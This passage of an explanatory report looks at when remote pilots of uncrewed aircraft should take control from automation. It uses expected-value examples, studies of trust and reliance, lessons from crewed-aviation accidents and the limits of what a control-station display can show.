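In these terms, a pilot over-intervenes by taking control when (h − a)L is less than C. The values of a and h should be the true chances for faults that look the same from the control station, because a pilot can't act on differences that nobody there could see. These values need not match the pilot's own estimates, so a pilot who takes control because of a mistaken belief about the automation still over-intervenes.

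### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that some faults are of a kind the aircraft's designers planned for and others are not. The aircraft recovers by itself from 98 per cent of the planned-for faults but only 30 per cent of the others. A pilot who takes over saves it 85 per cent of the time in both cases, and intervening costs nothing. If q is the chance that a fault is one the designers planned for, then:

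a = 0.98q + 0.30(1 − q)

If q is 0.9, a is 0.912. That is higher than 0.85, so the pilot should wait. A pilot who believes q is only 0.6 will calculate a as 0.708 and take over. If q is actually 0.9, the pilot will lose 15 aircraft in every 100 such faults, whereas the automation would have lost about nine.

The two choices are equally good when q is about 0.81. A pilot who estimates q at 0.82 is too pessimistic but still correctly leaves the automation in control, while one who estimates it at 0.80 takes over. A difference in trust may therefore have no effect on behaviour unless it crosses this threshold, in which case even a small difference can reverse the decision.

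Waiting was the right choice in the example, but the aircraft still crashes in about nine faults out of 100 when the pilot waits. Since taking over, the wrong choice, ends safely 85 times out of 100, one accident or one successful rescue is poor evidence of whether the pilot decided well.

### Too many takeovers, or the wrong ones

A pilot who can tell the two kinds of fault apart could do better than one who always waits. The table uses the same invented figures, with 90 faults that were planned for and ten that were not.

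| What the pilot does | Takeovers per 100 faults | Expected crashes per 100 faults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always takes over | 100 | 15.0 |
| Never takes over | 0 | 8.8 |
| Takes over in ten faults chosen at random | 10 | 9.4 |
| Takes over only in the ten unplanned-for faults | 10 | 3.3 |

The last two pilots take over equally often, but one loses almost three times as many aircraft as the other. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a starker example, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is right two times in three. People who follow two-thirds of its recommendations could make the right decision every time or only a third of the time, depending on which recommendations they reject.

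Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two kinds of error in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They first work out how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the machine when it and the person disagree. Someone who follows it less often than that under-relies on it, and they call the resulting drop in performance "reliance loss". They call the rest of the shortfall "discrimination loss", which comes from following the machine in the wrong cases. The pilot in the table who picks ten faults at random has only discrimination loss, since ten is the right number of takeovers.

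Other researchers often judge reliance by whether the machine proved right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that standard, a pilot who sensibly waited would have over-relied whenever the aircraft crashed. Guo and colleagues point out that this standard can produce a contradiction. In some experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its bad advice, which the usual definition counts as following it too much.

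The expected-value test is difficult to apply to real takeovers because the aircraft can't fly the same fault twice, with and without a takeover. Paired trials can supply that comparison. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested a robot with and without an AI supervisor that could step in. The supervised robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. But of the 85 tasks the robot failed alone, it failed only 48 with supervision, which implies that supervision rescued the other 37.

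Supervision therefore seems to have helped overall, despite turning some successes into failures. Even in a paired trial, one pair of runs doesn't prove that an intervention was a mistake, because the robot might have failed on a second attempt without it. Researchers testing remote pilots would need to run each simulated fault many times under automatic control to estimate a, and many times with a pilot in control to estimate h.

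### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

The rule compares a with h, and people seem to make a similar comparison. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that operators weigh their trust in automation against confidence in their ability to do the job by hand. In the experiments, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing between manual and automatic control as they went, and rated their trust and self-confidence. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) also describes these experiments.

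In the second of four experiments, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards one kind of control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and the individual biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. Models of this type usually include a person's earlier behaviour, so the close fit may partly reflect people carrying on as before. Participants could also change their minds over a series of trials, whereas a remote pilot may have to make one quick decision about a fault.

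Pilots can therefore take over too often because they overrate h, as well as because they underrate a. In the worked example, a pilot might correctly put the aircraft's chance of recovery at 0.912 but put his or her own chance of saving it at 0.95. This pilot takes over and, like the one who distrusted the automation, loses six extra aircraft per 100 faults. A trust questionnaire would not reveal the problem, because the pilot's trust in the automation is accurate.

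Pilots from crewed aircraft could be especially prone to this mistake. The professional pilots in Wheatcroft's experiment were the most confident group but did not make significantly better decisions than the others. However, Wheatcroft's team asked how confident they were in their choice of response, not in their ability to fly the aircraft. A pilot's confidence in hand-flying may be justified in a cockpit but too high at a control station, where the picture is poorer and the controls respond late.

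Fatigue may make the comparison less accurate. A tired pilot flies less well, so h falls and the case for leaving the automation in control gets stronger. But *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which people who grew tired while doing several tasks at once became less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. Switching it on takes some effort, which may be why tired people put it off. For a remote pilot, the automation is usually already on and taking over is what takes effort, so fatigue might make the pilot more likely to leave it running.

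Operators in Lee's fourth experiment checked automation more often when they did not trust it, like the airline pilots who closely monitored automation they distrusted. A remote pilot can do this only if there is time.

### How delay and time change the choice

The pilot's chance of saving the aircraft depends on how much time is left. Suppose an aircraft will hit the ground in four seconds. A pilot who takes two seconds to understand the fault, then waits a second for a command to travel by satellite and its effect to appear on the display, has about one second left to correct any mistake. With a minute left, the same pilot might have a good chance of saving the aircraft. Automation on board doesn't wait for the radio link, so the link's delay lowers the pilot's chance of saving the aircraft but not the automation's.

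Inagaki analysed a similar problem in crewed aircraft, where an engine fails during take-off. Before each flight, the crew know a decision speed called V1. The standard rule is to abandon the take-off if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise to continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to close the throttles.

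Inagaki built a mathematical model in which the alert could be false, the pilot could misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions had different consequences. In this model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those points, the better choice depends on the situation.

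This result applies only loosely to uncrewed aircraft, since a fault in flight may have no equivalent of V1. But when an uncrewed aircraft is close to the ground, its pilot also has less and less time in which taking control can help. The Watchkeeper pilot who cut the engine 12 metres up would have had little time to see whether the automatic go-around was working.

The act of taking control can also go wrong. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to go around, then decided to land without following the procedure for cancelling that mode. The pilot pushed the aircraft down while the autopilot commanded a climb, and each responded to the other with stronger inputs. Any estimate of h has to include the chance that the automation is still carrying out an earlier command.

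Waiting to take control can also be dangerous. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost its rightmost engine in February 1985, near the end of a tiring flight from Taipei. The aircraft began to roll right, and the autopilot counteracted the roll. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he looked for the cause, and he did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting. He switched to manual control only after the autopilot reached its limit and the nose and right wing dropped. He recovered at 9,500 feet and landed safely in San Francisco.

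The crew had been trained to take over manually after such a failure, but they had forgotten this. Although the landing was safe, the delay was a mistake because it left the pilot with a much harder recovery to fly. A pilot determined never to intervene unnecessarily could make the same mistake.

If there is time, watching the aircraft briefly can help the pilot decide. The pilot in the worked example, who put q at 0.6, would need to raise that estimate to about 0.81 before waiting looked like the better choice. A sign that appears three times as often in planned-for faults as in others, such as the aircraft promptly starting the correct manoeuvre, would be enough to do this. The pilot should keep watching only while the information gained is worth more than the chance of recovery lost by waiting.

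*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a mathematical study of people supervising AI agents, models a supervisor who chooses how much effort to spend checking the AI's work, as well as when to take control and when to give it back. In one example, a coding agent looks for a file in the wrong place after already finding the right location. The human could take over, leave it alone, or take the middle option of checking its next claims more carefully. A remote pilot who notices one odd turn has much the same choices, as long as the aircraft is high enough that another would do no harm.

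### Why a sceptical pilot may stay sceptical

A pilot who underrates the automation can be slow to learn otherwise from experience, even if he or she weighs the evidence perfectly. Statisticians often represent uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, which has two numbers that work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. A sceptical pilot's belief about *a* could be written as Beta(7,3). Its mean is 7 divided by 10, or 0.70, and the belief is about as firm as if the pilot had seen seven recoveries and three crashes.

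Each recovery the pilot watches adds one to the first number, and each crash adds one to the second. After ten recoveries in a row, the belief becomes Beta(17,3), with a mean of 0.85, which equals the pilot's own chance of saving the aircraft in the worked example. The pilot would have a reason to prefer waiting only after an eleventh recovery.

If the true value of a is 0.912, the chance of ten recoveries in a row is only about 40 per cent. With the usual mixture of recoveries and crashes, the pilot would need to watch about 25 faults before the estimate rose above 0.85. Serious faults are rare, so few pilots are likely to see that many.

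A pilot who takes over every time never sees the aircraft recover on its own, so the estimate stays at 0.70. Of every 100 takeovers, 85 end safely, and the pilot may count each of these as an aircraft saved from the automation. In the example, the automation would have saved about 91 of those 100 aircraft. With experience, a pilot can therefore become more confident in taking over without gaining any evidence that it was necessary.

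Engineers who train robots also have to decide what a success shows when a person took over partway through. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a training method called TORL-VLA, which prevents a robot's earlier actions from getting credit for a success that came after someone stepped in. More generally, the paper calls for records of who was acting at each moment, why control changed hands, and which later results can fairly count as evidence about the earlier decision. An operator of uncrewed aircraft could keep similar records. A safe landing after a takeover would then count as evidence about the pilot's skill, but not about the automation.

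Pilots can also learn about the automation from simulators, test results and colleagues' flights. A sceptic may give these less weight than personal experience, but a pilot who always intervenes has no other way to see what would have happened without intervention.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule is most useful when someone knows a and h, but for rare faults nobody may know either accurately. A manufacturer can simulate an expected fault many times, but the worst surprises come from faults that nobody thought to simulate. The figures can also change after a software update or as parts wear out.

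People are slow to notice when automation becomes less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an automated aid whose reliability could fall by 5 or 10 per cent without warning. They were more likely to report a problem when the fall was larger and when they had seen more trials, up to 100. They were less likely to report a small fall if the aid had started at 90 per cent reliability than at 75. A remote pilot may see an aircraft's contingency behaviour only a few times a year, far too rarely to notice a change of that size.

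Being held responsible for a crash can also give a pilot a reason not to do what is best for the aircraft. Suppose the pilot in the worked example knows the correct figures but expects more blame for a crash after doing nothing than for one after trying to help. Waiting leads to 8.8 crashes per 100 faults, and taking over leads to 15. If the pilot considers the first kind of crash more than 1.7 times as bad as the second, taking over is better for the pilot, but the owner loses about six more aircraft per 100 faults. The pilot's trust is already accurate, so improving it would not solve this problem, but changing how the employer or the law assigns blame might.

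Some evidence suggests that people feel more responsible when they work with machines than with other people. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) asked people to run a simulated plant in which they could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to delegate when people thought they were handing over to a machine. This may be because they expected to share responsibility with another person but to carry it alone with automation. Crewed pilots, who learn that they have a duty to act, may feel this responsibility especially strongly.

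Some designers believe a person should always have final authority over automation. Inagaki considers this principle reasonable but argues that designers should analyse the risks before assuming it holds in every situation. Giving the computer final authority would prevent some over-interventions, but it would leave unclear who is responsible for a crash that the pilot could have prevented.

Finally, a pilot with two seconds to act can't estimate four quantities and compare them. Airlines avoid this problem by working out V1 before take-off, so the crew has a simple rule to apply. Where no such rule exists, experienced people seldom calculate the odds of each option. They tend to recognise a familiar kind of situation and respond as they have learned to.

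## Habits and expectations carried over from the cockpit

Pilots of crewed aircraft learn to recognise trouble from the cockpit and respond with its controls. If they carry these habits over to a control station, they may take over from the automation when the same signs mean something different or the same response works less well.

Habits from crewed aviation can explain over-intervention only if pilots are taught to take over from automation that misbehaves, and training texts show that they are. Pilots must also form lasting expectations from that teaching, bring them to a different kind of aircraft and act on them during a fault. Researchers have tested whether handling skills transfer to uncrewed aircraft, but the transfer of pilots' readiness to take over is still an inference.

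### What airline pilots learn to do

Airbus' *Operations Golden Rules*, a briefing note for trainees revised in January 2004, includes the rule "When things don't go as expected, Take over". If the aircraft leaves the path or targets the crew set and there is no time to work out why, the pilot should immediately switch to a simpler kind of control. If the flight management system is steering along a stored route, the pilot changes to selected guidance, dialling in a heading or altitude for the autopilot to follow. If the aircraft is already on selected guidance, the pilot flies by hand.

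The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) had already published almost the same rule in its material on preventing approach and landing accidents. The American business-aviation association NBAA (2014) passed on similar advice that pilots must be "willing and able to intervene" when automation does not perform as expected.

Accident figures help explain the hurry. Airbus cites the Foundation's finding that slow or delayed crew action was a factor in 45 per cent of approach and landing accidents. But 72 per cent involved inaction or the wrong action, and 74 per cent involved poor decisions. Acting faster would not have prevented all of those accidents and might have made some worse.

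In an emergency, Airbus tells pilots to understand the situation before acting, delay action where they can, and use the autopilot to reduce their workload. Pilots must be especially careful with actions they can't undo. For example, before one pilot shuts off the fuel to an engine, the other has to confirm it.

A remote pilot who followed all of these rules would often wait before taking over. If cockpit training does cause over-intervention, pilots must be remembering the instruction to take over better than its conditions. That is plausible, because a short command is easier to recall under pressure than advice about when to delay, but it is a guess that the training texts can't confirm.

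The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on responsibility in *Flightpath Management* (2022), its non-binding advice to airlines. Keeping the aircraft on a safe path comes before every other task, and each pilot must be able to fly that path by hand. If an automated system enters the wrong mode or disengages unexpectedly, the crew should be able to restore its previous state or switch it off. They analyse what went wrong only afterwards. This order suits an airliner because its pilots can fly it well with the system off.

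The FAA says crews should normally not engage automation during an upset, when the aircraft is in an abnormal and dangerous state, unless it has a system designed specifically for upset recovery. Crews with such a system should learn to use it, check that it is working and intervene quickly if it is not. Contingency behaviour in uncrewed aircraft is a similar kind of system, so a remote pilot should let it work while watching for signs that it has failed.

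All of this advice is for airlines, and many remote pilots never worked for one. Most of the pilots in Grindley's interviews who had cockpit experience had only a modest amount, and some may never have read an airline's rules on automation. If they had a habit of taking over from the automation, it more likely came from basic flying training, where students fly by hand much of the time.

### The duty to act and the expectation of manual control

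US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The FAA tells airlines that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times. It also warns that policies that cover only the use of automation can shift that responsibility onto the machine.

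A pilot used to having final responsibility and authority for an aircraft may find it hard not to intervene when an uncrewed aircraft behaves unexpectedly. But US rules for small uncrewed aircraft give the remote pilot in command the same responsibility and authority, so the legal duty alone can't explain a difference between remote pilots from different backgrounds. Any difference would have to come from how they learned to carry out that duty. Cockpit training may lead pilots to associate responsibility with flying the aircraft themselves, although a pilot who decides to let a sound automated recovery procedure run is also acting responsibly.

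Crewed training also teaches pilots that they can always fly by hand. To teach this, Airbus recommends letting every trainee fly the simulator with only the stick or yoke, the rudder and the thrust levers, and introducing the automation gradually. The FAA requires airline pilots to be able to fly manually at any time, even for a whole flight.

The expectation that a pilot can take over manually is wrong for Watchkeeper, whose pilots have no stick, and only partly right for a Reaper on a satellite link. It holds better for some experimental aircraft. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a two-seat light aeroplane with an advanced autopilot, which a pilot could supervise from on board or from the ground. The ground station had its own flight controls, so a remote pilot could take over manually.

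The airline instruction to take over makes sense in a cockpit, where h, the chance that the aircraft survives under the pilot's control, is usually high. A pilot who brings that estimate to a control station may overestimate h.

Some pilots clearly revise their estimate of manual control, as those in Grindley's interviews did when they had no way to fly by hand. Pilots may find it easier to learn that manual control is missing than to learn that it is available but much less effective than in a cockpit.

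### When cockpit automation surprises its crew

Pilots may also come to a control station remembering automation that worked poorly. *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck*, guidance from Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS), gives two root causes for crews' trouble with automatic flight modes: poor training and knowledge of the system, and automation that unexpectedly did not suit the flying the crew had to do.

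In the example from CAAS, a pilot moves the flight controls in a way that would be right with the autopilot off. But the automatic thrust system is still on, in a mode that does not support that movement, so the aircraft ends up on the wrong path or at the wrong speed. The pilots at Nagoya had a similar problem.

Pilots could draw opposite lessons from this. One might decide to switch the automation off early next time. Another might decide never to touch the controls before checking what the automation is doing, because the trouble came from taking over only part of the job. The second lesson would make a remote pilot slower to intervene.

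Crews also make mistakes that the automation then carries out. The FAA cites an airline-industry report in which pilots failed to notice 44 per cent of a sample of errors in entering data or using the automation. A pilot who remembers such an error may trust the computer more than their own typing.

No study seems to have followed pilots from a bad experience with cockpit automation to a job at a control station. Airline pilots generally seem to grow more comfortable with automation over time, so if unpleasant surprises leave lasting distrust, it may affect only a minority of them.

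### How a schema guides attention

The psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed the perceptual cycle model in 1976 to explain how people perceive the world while acting in it. The cycle starts with a schema, the mental template a person has built from training and experience. The schema shapes what the person expects, and those expectations guide what they do and where they look. What they find confirms or changes the schema, and the cycle repeats.

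People tend to find what they look for. Pilots with a mistaken schema can't correct it if they don't look at the evidence against it, even when that evidence is in plain view on a display.

The crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, in January 1989 is an example from crewed aviation. A fan blade broke in the left engine, and the crew shut down the healthy right one. A gauge showed strong vibration in the left engine, but the captain rarely looked at vibration gauges because he had found them unreliable in other aircraft. The left engine later failed during the approach, and 47 people died.

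The captain's distrust may have been reasonable in the aircraft where he learned it, but in the newer 737 it kept him from using a gauge that could have corrected the mistake. His distrust was only part of the cause, because other things also misled the crew, including a reduction in the shaking after they throttled back the right engine. The case shows that pilots can carry distrust from one crewed aircraft to another, but not how often they carry it from a cockpit to a control station.

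### An unexpected descent

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is cruising at 15,000 feet when it lowers its nose and begins to descend without a command. Its designers programmed it to descend if its airspeed falls too low, because flying too slowly can make it stall and drop out of control. The pilot sees the height falling but doesn't yet know why. The table follows two pilots through the perceptual cycle in this case.

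| | Pilot who suspects a failed autopilot | Pilot who suspects a programmed response |
|---|---|---|
| Expects | The aircraft will keep descending until someone stops it | The aircraft will level off once it has enough speed |
| Looks at | Height and nose angle | Airspeed and status messages |
| Does | Takes over and raises the nose | Waits and watches the speed |
| If ice has slowed the aircraft | May cause a stall | Lets a sound recovery continue |
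| If the speed sensor is wrong | Stops an unnecessary descent | Lets the aircraft lose height for no reason |

The pilot who suspects that the autopilot has failed is following a sensible airline habit. When an airliner leaves the altitude its crew selected, the automation is usually not doing what they wanted. In this uncrewed aircraft, the same departure could mean that the automation is working as its designers intended. In that case, the departure should raise the pilot's estimate of a, the chance that the aircraft recovers by itself, but expectations from the cockpit would lead the pilot to lower it.

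Cockpit training could also save the aircraft. If the speed sensor has iced up and reads too low, the automation responds to a problem that doesn't exist. US airline pilots have to practise flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, so one might quickly see that the power setting and nose angle don't fit the displayed speed. Several of Grindley's interviewees had dealt with failed air-data sensors.

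The pilot needs a reason to check the speed, and a low-speed warning would provide one whichever schema the pilot started with. Without that warning, a pilot who suspects the autopilot may raise the nose, see the aircraft stop losing height and take this as proof that the autopilot was at fault, while the aircraft is still slowing towards a stall.

The model makes this sequence easy to follow, but it can also explain almost any decision after the event. If a pilot takes over, the explanation is a cockpit schema, and if the same pilot waits, it is a different schema. To test the model, researchers would have to predict where pilots from each background will look during a fault, record their eye movements, and check whether the predicted difference appears before the decision to take over.

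Grindley's interview questions roughly match the parts of the cycle, but someone who knows how an event ended can easily misremember looking at the right display.

### What carries over from crewed flying

Psychologists call it positive transfer when earlier learning improves performance on a new task, and negative transfer when it makes performance worse. The same experience can cause both. For example, a pilot may quickly understand why an uncrewed aircraft is losing speed but then overcorrect because the controls respond late.

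In 2002, Schreiber, Lyon, Martin and Confer ran the best-known experiment on how flying experience transfers to uncrewed aircraft (summarised in Williams, 2007, *Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Medical Certification Requirements*). They compared seven groups learning to fly the Predator, ranging from people who had never flown to people with earlier Predator experience. The group without flying experience did significantly worse than the others, and the group with Predator experience did significantly better. The remaining groups all performed at about the same level, although they differed in how much and what kind of flying they had done.

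Flying experience therefore helped, but only up to a point. Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005) reports a study by the Air Force's research laboratory, probably part of the same research, which found that 150 to 200 hours of flight time was enough for most pilots to perform basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. This suggests that the benefit levels off at around that range.

These results show little sign of harmful habits in basic handling. If each extra year in a cockpit made pilots worse at flying the Predator, the more experienced groups should have done worse than the less experienced ones. Good and bad effects may have cancelled out, but any bad effect on handling was not large enough to show.

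Schreiber's team tested only stick-and-rudder skills. Participants did not have to decide whether to let the aircraft handle a fault on its own, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the idea that cockpit experience makes pilots too ready to take over. Williams adds that the experiment left out communication and airspace management, and did not show whether simulator training would have given beginners the same advantage.

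An experiment by Fogel and colleagues (1973) suggests that practice and better controls can narrow the gap. Navy attack pilots, radio-control hobbyists and people with neither kind of experience flew a simulated uncrewed strike aircraft. The Navy pilots scored best, but the other two groups improved significantly over the sessions. Everyone flew better when the joystick set the aircraft's bank and pitch directly than when it moved the control surfaces. McKinley later found that gamers landed a simulated drone as well as pilots did, which also suggests that people can learn much of this skill outside a cockpit.

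There is less evidence of negative transfer. *Annotated Bibliography* (Torrence, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 88 documents for the FAA, reports that some researchers want remote pilots to learn motor skills separately from those of crewed flying. This suggests that old movements might interfere with new ones, but Torrence and colleagues say the idea needs more empirical research. Aviation Today mentions evidence that experienced pilots may need to unlearn their dependence on motion and peripheral vision, especially for landing.

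### Habits that help and habits that may not

Knowledge of aircraft systems is one of the safer things for pilots to carry over from the cockpit. Torrence and colleagues conclude that remote pilots seem to need about as much knowledge of aerodynamics and systems as crewed pilots do, though perhaps less hand and foot coordination. A pilot who understands how ice affects a wing is more likely to recognise a sensible automatic response to icing. But knowing how one aircraft's automation works can mislead a pilot about another's.

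Experience of weather should help too. Some of Grindley's pilots stepped in to avoid bad weather, which an aircraft can't do for itself without a suitable sensor or forecast. The pilot then has information the automation lacks, which is one of the best reasons to step in. No study seems to have directly tested whether cockpit-trained pilots judge weather better from a control station.

US Air Force instructors have seen broader benefits from flying experience. In January 2009 the service began a trial that trained people with no flying background to operate the Predator and Reaper. An official told FlightGlobal that the students lacked situational awareness (a grasp of what was happening around the aircraft) and experience in managing a mission. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014) reports that five years later a squadron compared students from the new remote-pilot course with those from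 the traditional pilot course, which led a major to call a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation".

The instructors watched the students work, so their views deserve some weight. But the two courses differed in more than cockpit time, and the traditional one may have selected different people. Williams points out that pilots without crewed experience successfully fly the US Army's Hunter and Shadow aircraft. Crewed experience may shorten training without being essential.

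Discipline in emergencies could carry over as well. Crewed pilots practise checklists, divide tasks and confirm drastic actions with each other. The 2026 review *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* describes a German survey in which 88 professional drone pilots judged 38 competencies. The pilots tended to assign emergency competencies to refresher training because these skills need constant practice. A pilot who last rehearsed an engine failure in a cockpit ten years ago may still feel confident despite having forgotten the routine.

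The review also describes an analysis of US military accidents between 1994 and 2003, in which deliberate rule-breaking was much more common among Army operators than among Air Force or Navy operators. Of the three services, only the Air Force required crewed experience, so differences in aircraft and supervision may explain more of the gap than crewed experience does.

Flying experience does not guarantee better judgement. Aviation Today reports an Air Force study in which experienced military pilots made as many judgement errors as enlisted operators without military flight training. Some of what looks like cockpit discipline may be temperament. Torrence and colleagues describe a review of three years of performance ratings for remote pilots, in which personality traits, including conscientiousness, predicted performance, but aptitude scores did not predict it over the whole period.

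The habits most likely to cause trouble include treating an unexplained movement as a failure, expecting manual control to work as it does in a cockpit, and switching automation off before finding out what it is doing. Pilots have good reason for each of these habits in crewed aviation. Retraining them to drop the habits altogether would be a mistake, since an unexplained movement is sometimes a failure.

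### Shared fate

Unlike a remote pilot, a pilot on board an aircraft will probably be hurt if it crashes. Researchers call this "shared fate", and some think losing it changes how pilots judge risk. Joslin argues in *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’* that remote pilots can become detached from the aircraft's safety and take unnecessary risks. The 2026 review cites a similar concern from Wheatcroft and colleagues that a pilot on the ground may manoeuvre more aggressively.

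Having nothing personal at stake could make a remote pilot more or less likely to take over from the automation. The pilot might try a risky manual recovery that nobody would attempt from on board, or might stay calm and let the automation finish, whereas someone in the falling aircraft would find it almost impossible to keep their hands off the controls.

All remote pilots sit safely on the ground, so the loss of shared fate can't directly explain why those with cockpit experience would intervene more. It could explain this only if they still react as though they were on board. Years of personal danger might have taught them to act early whenever an aircraft does something odd, but might equally have taught them to avoid rash manoeuvres and leave a stable aircraft alone.

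The expected-value rule limits how much this could matter. In the earlier example, a takeover was worthwhile only if it raised the aircraft's chance of survival by more than one percentage point. A pilot who felt that a crash was ten times worse would take over for a gain of more than a tenth of a point. But however bad the crash seems, a takeover that lowers the aircraft's chance of survival is never worthwhile under the rule. Fear could still cause that mistake by distorting the pilot's estimates of h and a.

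Joslin's evidence for detachment includes transcripts from US military accidents. In one, a crew member says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." People often speak flatly under stress, so the casual tone may not reflect detachment, and a few selected quotations can't show that the crew took risks they would have refused if they had been on board.

Joslin also reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when a motion platform lets them feel the aircraft move, but does not name the studies. Even if the result is solid, a sense of danger may not explain it, because the motion also lets the pilot feel how hard the aircraft is turning, which could make anyone fly more gently. Accident statistics don't settle the matter either. As Joslin notes, the standard scheme for classifying human factors in accidents doesn't directly account for shared fate, so analysts who use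 the scheme have no regular way to count the accidents in which shared fate played a part.

An aircraft that pilots can fly from on board or from the ground offers a better test. Researchers could give the same pilots the same simulated faults in both places and record when they took over. The ground station would have to reproduce the cockpit's view, motion and control response as closely as possible, or the pilots might behave differently because they had less information.

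## What a remote pilot cannot see, hear or feel during a fault

Even a remote pilot who has never sat in a cockpit can have good reason to doubt an uncrewed aircraft, because almost everything they know about it comes from a screen. During a fault, the screen may show old or wrong information, or leave out what they most need. The pilot may then lose confidence in an aircraft that is flying well.

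### From the sensor to the screen

An airspeed reading starts at a probe that measures air pressure. An onboard computer turns the pressure into a speed, which the autopilot uses to fly the aircraft. A radio also sends the speed to the ground, where software decodes it and puts it on the pilot's display. The reading can go wrong at any of these steps.

| Where the fault occurs | What can go wrong | What the pilot may see | What the autopilot has |
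|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Ice blocks the probe | A believable but wrong speed | The same wrong speed |
| Onboard computer | It processes a good measurement badly | A wrong speed, or none | Possibly the same wrong speed |
| Radio link | The signal arrives late or stops | An old speed, or none | The current speed |
| Ground software | The program locks up | A steady, normal-looking speed | The current speed |
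| Display | Another window covers the reading | No speed | The current speed |

A blocked probe can mislead both the pilot and the autopilot, whereas a fault in the radio link or the control station misleads only the pilot, while the autopilot still receives good information.

Ordinary delay has little effect on a reading that changes slowly. If an aircraft descends at 1,000 feet per minute and its height takes half a second to reach the screen, the displayed height is off by about eight feet. If the display freezes for 30 seconds, the error grows to 500 feet, and the aircraft appears to be flying level. Grindley and colleagues report from their interviews that remote pilots can easily overlook old or incorrect data, which makes threats harder to detect.

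A remote pilot may also be unable to tell whether a command has worked. Hobbs lists a lack of feedback on pilots' inputs among the known weaknesses of control stations. Suppose a pilot commands an aircraft to turn 20 degrees to the right and sees no change. The command may never have arrived, or the automation may have rejected it. The aircraft may also have turned already while the screen still shows the old heading, and a second command would then turn it another 20 degrees.

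Pilots sometimes judge the link by rougher signs than the strength indicator. Some told researchers that a "snowy" camera picture warned them they were about to lose the link.

Designers plan for a lost link, but a workstation that freezes while the link still works can be more confusing. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank describes the loss of a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance aircraft, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in August 2021. It had been flying for 14 hours when its ground workstation locked up. Its programming would have brought it home after such a failure, but the pilot did not cut the link, and the aircraft arrived too high to land. It attempted a missed approach and crashed north of the base. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft would have descended for a normal approach and landing if the pilot had cut the link.

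To let the automation work, that pilot had to give up the last connection with the aircraft. A pilot might refuse to do this out of distrust, but might also not realise that a frozen workstation can still affect the aircraft.

### Sound, vibration and motion

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and watch ice build up on the windscreen. Hobbs points out that a remote pilot has none of these cues and relies almost entirely on visual displays. A camera may help, but often gives only a narrow view. The link from the aircraft could also carry sound, but *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a study of how sound and pictures affect remote pilots' performance, reports that flights beyond the pilot's line of sight usually have no live sound.

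Hobbs quotes a remote pilot whose aircraft had a stuck throttle and kept climbing when it should have levelled off at a set height. The pilot had only digital gauges and a delayed signal, and did not notice until the aircraft was 300 feet too high. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot said, "you can feel the airplane leveling off". Another remote pilot apparently did not know that an aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Williams cites a 2005 review of US military accidents by Tvaryanas and colleagues, which found that a mistaken idea of the aircraft's position or attitude (the way it was pointing or tilting) influenced 10 per cent of uncrewed accidents.

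A pilot on board can also use sound and motion to check the instruments. Suppose, with invented figures, that engines stop once in 10,000 flying hours, and that a fault between sensor and screen falsely shows a stopped engine once in 1,000 hours. When the engine speed on the screen drops to zero, the odds are ten to one that the engine is still running. A pilot on board can tell by listening, but a remote pilot has to look for other signs, such as a loss of speed or height, which take time to appear and arrive over the same data link as the engine reading.

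This helps to explain why one of Grindley's interviewees disliked receiving information through a chain of computers. Crewed aircraft have computers too, but their pilots also get some evidence directly. A few interviewees had worked as safety pilots close to an uncrewed aircraft, and they said that hearing and seeing it change had helped them decide what to do.

Bodily sensations can mislead pilots. A pilot in cloud may feel level while the aircraft is banking, so instructors teach pilots to believe their instruments. Remote pilots don't have that problem, but if their instruments are wrong, they have little else to go on.

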